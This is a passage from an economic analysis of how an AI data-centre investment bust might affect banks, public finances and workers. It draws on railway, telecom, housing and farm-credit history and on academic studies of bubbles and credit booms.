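Governments and central banks usually respond to a financial shock by cutting interest rates and letting the deficit grow, but both are harder now than in 2008 or 2020. War in the Middle East has disrupted energy supplies and raised prices, and the major central banks have been tightening policy, and markets expect further rate increases, according to the ECB. Higher rates quickly raise interest payments for private-credit borrowers, because most of their loans have floating rates. The software company that owed $70 million pays another $700,000 a year for each percentage point increase.

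High inflation would still leave central banks some room to respond, though. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of government bonds to stop forced sales by pension funds, while it continued to raise interest rates. An AI bust would also lower inflation by reducing spending. The Bank of England thinks that AI investment may be raising real interest rates by increasing the demand for capital, and any such pressure would ease if construction stopped. A bust would be harder to manage if energy prices jumped again at the same time, because a central bank would then have to choose between supporting jobs and restraining prices.

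Governments also have less room to borrow. Public debt is still rising relative to output in many countries, and government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. In the Levy Institute's test of an AI bust, American government debt rises by almost 12 percentage points of GDP by 2028. At 5% interest, that extra debt costs about 0.6% of GDP a year, which is affordable. But total debt reaches 145% of GDP, so if investors demanded one more percentage point of interest on all of it, annual interest costs would eventually rise by about 1.5% of GDP. The reaction of bond investors therefore matters more than the size of the rescue. In May the ECB similarly warned that supporting households hit by energy prices could strain the finances of some heavily indebted euro-area countries.

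Replacing workers can reduce tax revenue even when it raises profits. An American clerk earning $80,000 generates about $21,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. If an AI service does the job for $8,000, the employer saves about $78,000, including its own payroll tax. At the 21% corporate rate, it owes about $16,000 more in tax, so the government loses about $5,000 a year before it pays any benefits. The government loses more if the employer passes the saving on to customers through lower prices, or spends it on equipment, whose full cost American companies can often deduct at once. The customers' extra spending would bring some tax back later. Across ten million jobs, the lost revenue would be about $46 billion a year if employers kept the whole saving as taxable profit, and up to $210 billion if they kept none of it. The $200 billion of income support would be an additional expense.

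## What past investment booms show

Railways and fibre-optic cables proved as useful as their promoters had promised, yet many investors who financed them during the booms lost most of their money. Some of the busts did little damage to banks, while others caused hundreds to fail. The table compares British railways in the 1840s, American railroads up to 1873 and American telecoms from 1996 to 2002 with the American housing boom that ended in 2008, which involved no new technology.

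| | British railways, 1840s | US railroads to 1873 | US telecoms, 1996–2002 | US housing to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment at its height | About 7% of GDP (1847) | Roughly 4% (1872) | 1.2% (2000) | 6.7% (early 2006) |
| Who put up the money | Mostly shareholders | Bondholders, many in Europe, and some banks | Shareholders, bondholders, equipment makers, some banks | Banks, government-backed mortgage companies, buyers of mortgage securities |
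| Life of the assets | Many decades | Decades | Decades for cables, a few years for electronics | Many decades |
| What ended the boom | Shareholders ran short of cash, and dividends disappointed | Investors stopped buying bonds for unfinished lines | Capacity far exceeded demand, and funding stopped | House prices fell, and short-term lenders fled |
| Who lost | Shareholders | Bondholders, shareholders, bank depositors | Shareholders, bondholders, equipment makers | Homeowners, banks, investors, taxpayers |
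| Bank failures | A few, mostly for other reasons | About 100 | 15 in 2001–2002, none large | 465 in 2008–2012 |

The size of an investment boom poorly predicts the damage it does. Britain's railway boom took a larger share of national output than America's, but far fewer banks closed. The hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP of roughly $32 trillion, although some of it goes abroad. That share is twice as large as in the telecom boom and much smaller than in the housing boom. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, investment in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s was in each case more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as AI investment was in mid-2025.

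### Two railway booms

In 1845 a British investor could buy a £20 railway share by paying a deposit of about £2 and promising to pay the rest as construction went on. Someone with £100 could take 50 shares and owe another £900. If the price of the part-paid share rose from £2 to £4, the investor doubled the £100. The railway company owed little to banks, but its shareholders had made binding promises that many could keep only by selling other assets. The hyperscalers' leases on unfinished data centres are similar, because the companies commit to payments long before they have to make them.

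British railway share prices peaked in 1845, but the companies demanded most of the money shareholders still owed on their shares in 1846 and 1847, during construction. The harvest failed in 1846, and Britain sent gold abroad to pay for grain. The Bank of England raised its interest rate to 8% in October 1847. Grain merchants went bankrupt, and a few banks closed, including the Royal Bank of Liverpool. The panic eased once the government let the Bank issue more notes than the law allowed. Historians still argue over how much the railways contributed to the panic. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, but the companies had raised most of their money from shareholders, so few lenders lost much and the trains kept running.

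American railroads relied much more on bonds. Builders laid about 7,000 miles of track in 1872 at around $50,000 a mile, or $350 million in total. Much of it crossed thinly settled country, where the railroads would earn income only after farmers arrived and towns grew. Jay Cooke & Company, a Philadelphia bank, had agreed to sell $100 million of bonds for one such line, the Northern Pacific. When investors lost interest, Cooke kept construction going with the bank's own funds, including depositors' money.

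Jay Cooke & Company, the bank financing the Northern Pacific Railroad, closed on 18 September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days, and about a hundred banks failed. Between 1873 and 1875, companies defaulted on about 36% of American corporate bonds by value. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875 and reached the Pacific coast only in 1883.

In an essay in Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith argues that the builders of railroads and telecom networks were early rather than wrong, since the country eventually used everything they built and more. American railroad investment peaked some years after the 1873 crash. But a lender needs the income to arrive before the loan falls due, and long-run usefulness does not guarantee that. A bondholder whose borrower defaulted in 1875 would have gained little from rail traffic in 1890.

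### Telecoms and the equipment makers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to new competitors, which raised money to build their own networks. Smith cites an estimate that telecom companies invested $120 billion in 2000. They borrowed mainly by selling bonds, because banks were more interested in lending for housing and to small businesses.

Equipment makers lent as well. By 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of a year's sales. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sent calls and data by radio between rooftops and would spend much of the loan on Lucent's products. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend any more. Winstar went bankrupt owing Lucent about $700 million, and another company bought what was left for about $40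 million. Lucent had many customers like Winstar, and when they failed it lost both their orders and the money it had lent them. Its shares, which had traded above $80, fell below $1 in 2002.

Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the campus in Ohio equals about a third of its yearly data-centre sales, a larger share than all of Lucent's guarantees combined. It is less worrying in that it shrinks over time and Nvidia has a much higher profit margin than Lucent had. But Nvidia, like Lucent, could lose sales and have to cover a customer's obligations in the same slump.

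WorldCom, a long-distance carrier that had hidden its troubles with false accounts, went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $40 billion of debt. But the 2001 recession lasted only eight months. Smith points out that American households' debt had not grown much relative to their incomes during the 1990s, so they did not have to spend years repaying it as they did after 2008.

Most of the new fibre carried no traffic in 2002, but it could stay in the ground until there was demand for it. A $10 billion railway that lasts fifty years would lose about $1 billion of its value if it stood idle for its first five. Over the same five idle years, a $10 billion data centre would lose $7 billion if it consisted of $6 billion of chips that last five years and $4 billion of buildings that last twenty. After an AI bust, the next owners would inherit sites and power connections, but lenders who had taken the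 chips as collateral would recover little.

### Why housing was different

Between 2000 and 2002 American shares lost more than $5 trillion of value. Losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, came to hundreds of billions of dollars, yet they did far more harm. Banks and investment firms held many of those mortgages and had very little capital to absorb losses. They had also bought the mortgages partly with borrowed money that their lenders could withdraw overnight. When house prices fell, those lenders could not tell which firms held the bad loans, so they cut back lending to nearly all of the firms.

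Other booms that ended badly for investors also differed in how much they hurt banks. Of the six that Aldasoro and colleagues compare with AI, two were followed by serious trouble at banks. Japanese banks lent heavily against commercial property in the 1980s and spent much of the next decade dealing with the losses. During the American oil boom of the 1970s, Penn Square, a small bank in Oklahoma City, made large numbers of oil loans and sold many of them to bigger banks. It failed in 1982, and the government rescued one of the buyers, Continental Illinois, in 1984. The Australian mining boom, the Canadian and American oil booms of the 2000s and the telecom boom slowed growth to varying degrees without bringing down a banking system.

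So far, the AI boom looks more like the telecoms boom than the housing boom in who would bear the losses. Shareholders stand to lose most, and bond investors, insurers and funds hold much of the debt. But the largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion at stake, and many of the developers' sites are as unfinished as the Northern Pacific railroad was in 1873. The banks' main protection is that, unlike Jay Cooke's bank, which financed that railroad, each has many other borrowers and much more capital.

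### Bubbles with and without bank credit

Estimating how often booms end in a crisis takes more than a handful of famous cases. *Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) assembles yearly data on share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2013. It defines a bubble as a rise in inflation-adjusted prices to more than one standard deviation above their trend, followed by a fall of about 15% or more within three years. Requiring a later fall excludes booms that turned out to be justified.

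They then sorted recessions by the kind of bubble that came before. They call a recession financial if a financial crisis began within two years before or after the recession started. The table covers the period after the Second World War, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Bubble before the recession | Recessions | With a financial crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2 | 8% |
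| Shares only | 37 | 7 | 19% |
| Housing only | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Shares and housing | 18 | 11 | 61% |

Bubbles in shares alone came before 30 recessions that involved no financial crisis. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016), a shorter account of the research, suggests this is because most people borrow to buy a house, while few savers borrow to buy shares.

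Credit also affects how long the damage lasts. In the 1870–2013 data, five years after the start of a recession with no bubble, output per person was about 6% above its starting level. After a share bubble, it was nearly 5% above that level if bank lending had grown slowly and about 2.5% above if lending had grown fast. After a housing bubble with fast lending growth, it was about 2% below its starting level. In the post-war data, once Jordà, Schularick and Taylor allowed for other economic conditions, share bubbles had no statistically clear effect on the recovery, however fast bank lending had grown. Housing bubbles with fast lending growth still reduced output per person by about 7.5 percentage points.

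If AI shares are in a bubble, the current boom belongs in the second row of the table, which is mildly reassuring. The 19% is the chance that a recession, if one occurs, comes with a financial crisis, so it is not a forecast for AI.

The figure also applies imperfectly to AI, because the data cover loans from banks and similar institutions but leave out bonds and loans from investment funds, which make up most AI debt. Most of the debt in the telecom boom was also of the kinds left out, which supports the view that such debt is safer for the banking system. But private-credit funds were tiny for nearly the whole period, so the study includes no bust in which they were among the main lenders.

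The record before the war is less comforting, since six of the ten recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone came with a financial crisis. Ten is a very small sample, and most of these recessions happened when governments did not insure deposits. But governments do not insure money in high-yield bond funds today either, and investors who want to sell before prices fall have some of the same reasons to hurry as depositors did in the panic of 1907.

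### How often fast business borrowing ends in a crisis

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) examines how likely a banking crisis is after borrowing and asset prices both rise quickly. It uses data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, including 50 crises. The paper defines a crisis as an episode in which either bank shares fall by more than 30% and many banks fail, or a bank's short-term funders rush to withdraw.

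The table groups every country and year by how much business debt had grown relative to GDP over the previous three years, and how much share prices had risen after inflation. It shows how often a crisis began within the next three years. In the top fifth for debt growth, debt rose by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP. In the top third for share prices, prices rose by more than about 30%.

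| Growth in share prices | Debt growth in the middle fifth | Debt growth in the next fifth up | Debt growth in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 4% | 7% | 19% |
| Middle third | 8% | 10% | 19% |
| Top third | 11% | 19% | 45% |

Rapid growth in business borrowing and share prices is much more dangerous when the two happen together. Greenwood and colleagues call this combination the business red zone. In the household red zone, which is based on household debt and house prices, the chance of a crisis was 37%. Countries were in both zones at once in 19 cases, including Japan in the late 1980s, and a crisis followed within three years in 15 of them.

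For the United States to enter the business red zone, business debt would have to have grown over three years by about $2.9 trillion more than it needed to keep pace with GDP. The Fed counts more than $1.1 trillion of outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing. Even if companies had borrowed all of it in those three years, it would have raised the ratio of business debt to GDP by only about 3.4 points. Adding about $650 billion for the seven largest firms' leases that have not yet started brings the increase to about 5.5 points.

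If other business debt had grown at the same rate as GDP, the country would fall in the middle fifth for debt growth or the next fifth up. When share prices were rising strongly, crises followed 11% of the time in the middle fifth and 19% in the next, compared with 45% in the red zone.

The total excludes the technology firms' purchase contracts because Greenwood and colleagues did not count such contracts in earlier booms. Adding them at face value could push the total past 9 points, but the result would not be comparable with Greenwood and colleagues' thresholds. Borrowing is still growing quickly, and a country can move from the middle of the table to its corner within a year or two.

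The 45% figure calls for caution. Of the 75 country-years in the red zone, 34 were followed by a crisis within three years, and the other 41 were false alarms. Those 34 came before only 20 of the 50 crises, because some crises are counted more than once. Denmark's 2008 crisis, for example, counts three times, for 2005, 2006 and 2007.

With looser thresholds, Greenwood and colleagues caught 33 of the 50 crises, but only 23% of the signals were right. The result does not depend on hindsight. When they set each year's thresholds using only data available by then, being in the red zone still raised the chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 in the main version.

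Crises also cross borders. In 2007 Germany was far from either red zone, but 33% of the countries in the sample were in the business red zone and 36% in the household one. A version of the model that accounted for this put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and one began in 2008. Countries that build few data centres may therefore not be safe from an American bust, especially if their insurers and pension funds have bought the bonds.

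The main difficulty in applying these odds to AI is that they cover only banking crises, and AI lending has moved some of the risk outside banks. If private-credit funds and life insurers took heavy losses while banks stayed open, Greenwood and colleagues' data would record no crisis, even if the economy suffered.

### Whether company debt is less dangerous than household debt

AI developers and cloud companies take on business debt, which has often done less harm than mortgages. *Zombies at Large* (Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues, 2021) covers 150 business cycles in 17 rich countries since the nineteenth century. It measures how much business and household debt grew relative to GDP in the five years before each downturn, including bonds and non-bank loans where records allow. It then tracks output per person over the following five years, adjusting for earlier growth, inflation, investment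 and interest rates.

Five years after a typical downturn, output per person was about 4% above its starting level. The result was almost the same if business debt had grown by an extra 10 percentage points of GDP beforehand. If household debt had grown by the same amount, output per person had only just returned to its starting level. Business borrowing made no clear difference even in recessions with a financial crisis or in the worst fifth of recessions.

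Their explanation is that companies can shed debt more easily than households can. When a company owes more than it is worth, its owners and lenders both gain from a deal that keeps a viable business going. If they cannot agree, the company closes and someone else buys its assets. A household cannot sell itself or issue shares, and its debts stay the same when its income falls.

If that explanation is right, business debt should do more damage in countries where bankruptcy is slow or costly. The researchers tested this on 65 business cycles between 1978 and 2019, using ratings of creditors' legal rights and of how much lenders recover from bankrupt companies. In countries with the least efficient systems, a business debt boom weakened the recovery almost as much as a household debt boom. Lenders there often keep hopeless companies alive to avoid admitting losses, and these "zombie" firms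 hold back healthier competitors.

Countries sometimes rewrite their bankruptcy laws after a bad recession, which could distort the comparison. The study therefore also used countries' legal traditions, which long predate these recessions, since bankruptcy tends to be cheaper under English-style common law than under civil law. The pattern was the same, though the estimates were less precise.

The United States has a common-law system and long experience reorganising bankrupt companies, so these results favour the calmer view of the revenue-shortfall case.

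The argument is weaker for chips, however. A bankruptcy that takes eighteen months uses up 30% of the life of a five-year chip, but only 3% of the life of a fifty-year railway. Delay therefore costs AI lenders more than it cost almost any earlier group of lenders, so they have a strong reason to settle quickly and will lose a lot if they don't.

Ivashina, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate Debt, Boom-Bust Cycles, and Financial Crises*, give business debt a much larger role. Their data cover 115 economies from 1940 to 2014 and show which industries borrowed. Companies accounted for two thirds of the growth in credit before crises and three quarters of the loans that went bad afterwards. Growth in corporate debt predicted crises about as well as growth in household debt did. In a revised version, Ivashina and colleagues report that corporate debt growth still predicts crises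 after allowing for household borrowing, and that recoveries are slower after crises preceded by a corporate debt boom.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. *Zombies at Large* measures how deep and long recessions were, whereas Ivashina and colleagues mainly study what comes before a crisis. A corporate debt boom could make a crisis more likely without making the average recession worse. The larger sample also includes many poorer countries, where courts may take longer to deal with failed companies, and *Zombies at Large* implies that company debt does more harm there. The two-thirds figure is weak evidence on its own, because companies may borrow more than households in most countries whether or not a crisis is coming.

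Evidence from rich countries with efficient bankruptcy courts is probably the better guide to how the US would recover from a data-centre bust. But the work on 115 economies gives reason to worry about the chance of a crisis. Its 2024 draft, as Ivashina summarises it, links crises to credit that flows disproportionately to a few sectors, such as construction and non-bank finance, both of which data centres involve.

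The revised version adds that company borrowing is more closely tied to later crises when the value of its collateral rises and falls with the economy. Chips are this kind of collateral, since their rents depend on demand for computing. A long lease signed by a company like Microsoft is steadier collateral, at least while that company is doing well.

### Booms in which productivity keeps growing

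Some credit booms end without a crisis. In *Good Booms, Bad Booms* (2020), Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez identified 87 credit booms in 34 countries between 1960 and 2010, of which 33 ended in a financial crisis. Both kinds of boom began with faster growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), but that growth faded much sooner in the booms that ended in a crisis.

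They explain the difference by how closely lenders examine collateral. Inspecting it costs money, so a lender may reasonably skip the inspection if the borrower is likely to repay from income. Suppose a bank lends $100 million against equipment that has a 20% chance of being worthless. If the borrower has a 5% chance of failing, the expected loss from bad collateral is $1 million ($100 million × 0.05 × 0.20), so a $1.5 million inspection is not worthwhile.

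As the boom goes on, borrowers with weaker projects get loans too. Once the chance of failure reaches 10%, the expected loss is $2 million and the bank starts to inspect the equipment. Borrowers whose equipment turns out to be worthless lose their credit all at once, including some whose projects would have succeeded. If productivity keeps growing, projects stay good enough that lenders have no reason to inspect, and the boom can end without a sudden loss of credit.

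This is a simplified model of short-term lending, and many AI loans run for years, but it fits the uncertainty over what used chips are worth. Lenders to the strongest tenants have little reason to estimate what a chip will resell for in 2030, because they expect the tenant to pay. A few failures among weaker neoclouds would give every lender a reason to estimate it, and lenders might then refuse to refinance borrowers who are still paying on time.

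It is unclear whether AI's contribution to productivity will last. Aldasoro and colleagues found little evidence that earlier investment booms raised growth over the following five years, even when new technology drove the boom, as in the 1990s. They studied only six cases, which is too few to rule out an exception.

Lasting productivity growth would benefit lenders to data centres, but it might come from replacing workers. The borrowers in Gorton and Ordoñez's model are firms, so it leaves out mortgage defaults caused by falling wages. A boom that counts as good in their model could therefore still lower wages and cause mortgage defaults.

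### Loans to people whose work disappears

None of the earlier booms financed machines meant to replace so much paid work. Railways ruined many coach and canal businesses, but in 1847 about a quarter of a million people were building railways in Britain alone. The telecom networks put few people out of work at first. In both cases jobs disappeared mainly when construction stopped, and workers face the same danger in the revenue-shortfall case. Data centre construction also employs many builders and electricians, but AI could take over office work while construction continues.

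The statistical studies cannot fill this gap, because their warning signs are based on how fast people have borrowed, and the wage-loss case can happen without a borrowing boom. American household debt was still shrinking relative to GDP in late 2026, so the household red zone would give no signal. The studies do show that recessions tend to be long when families struggle with debt. But the families studied had borrowed too much for the income they expected, and families who lose an income they had good reason to expect may behave differently.

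The nearest precedent may be American farming in the 1920s. Farmers had borrowed to buy land during the First World War, when crop prices were high. Prices then collapsed, mainly because European farms recovered, and loans that had looked sound at wartime prices became hard to repay. Tractors later added to the supply of crops by freeing land that had grown feed for horses. More than 5,000 American banks failed between 1921 and 1929, most of them small and rural.

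Those banks had each lent to farmers in only one or two counties, so one fall in prices could ruin most of their borrowers. Today's large mortgage lenders have customers in every occupation and region. Job losses among accountants or programmers would affect all of these lenders at once, but loans to those workers would make up a much smaller share of each lender's business.
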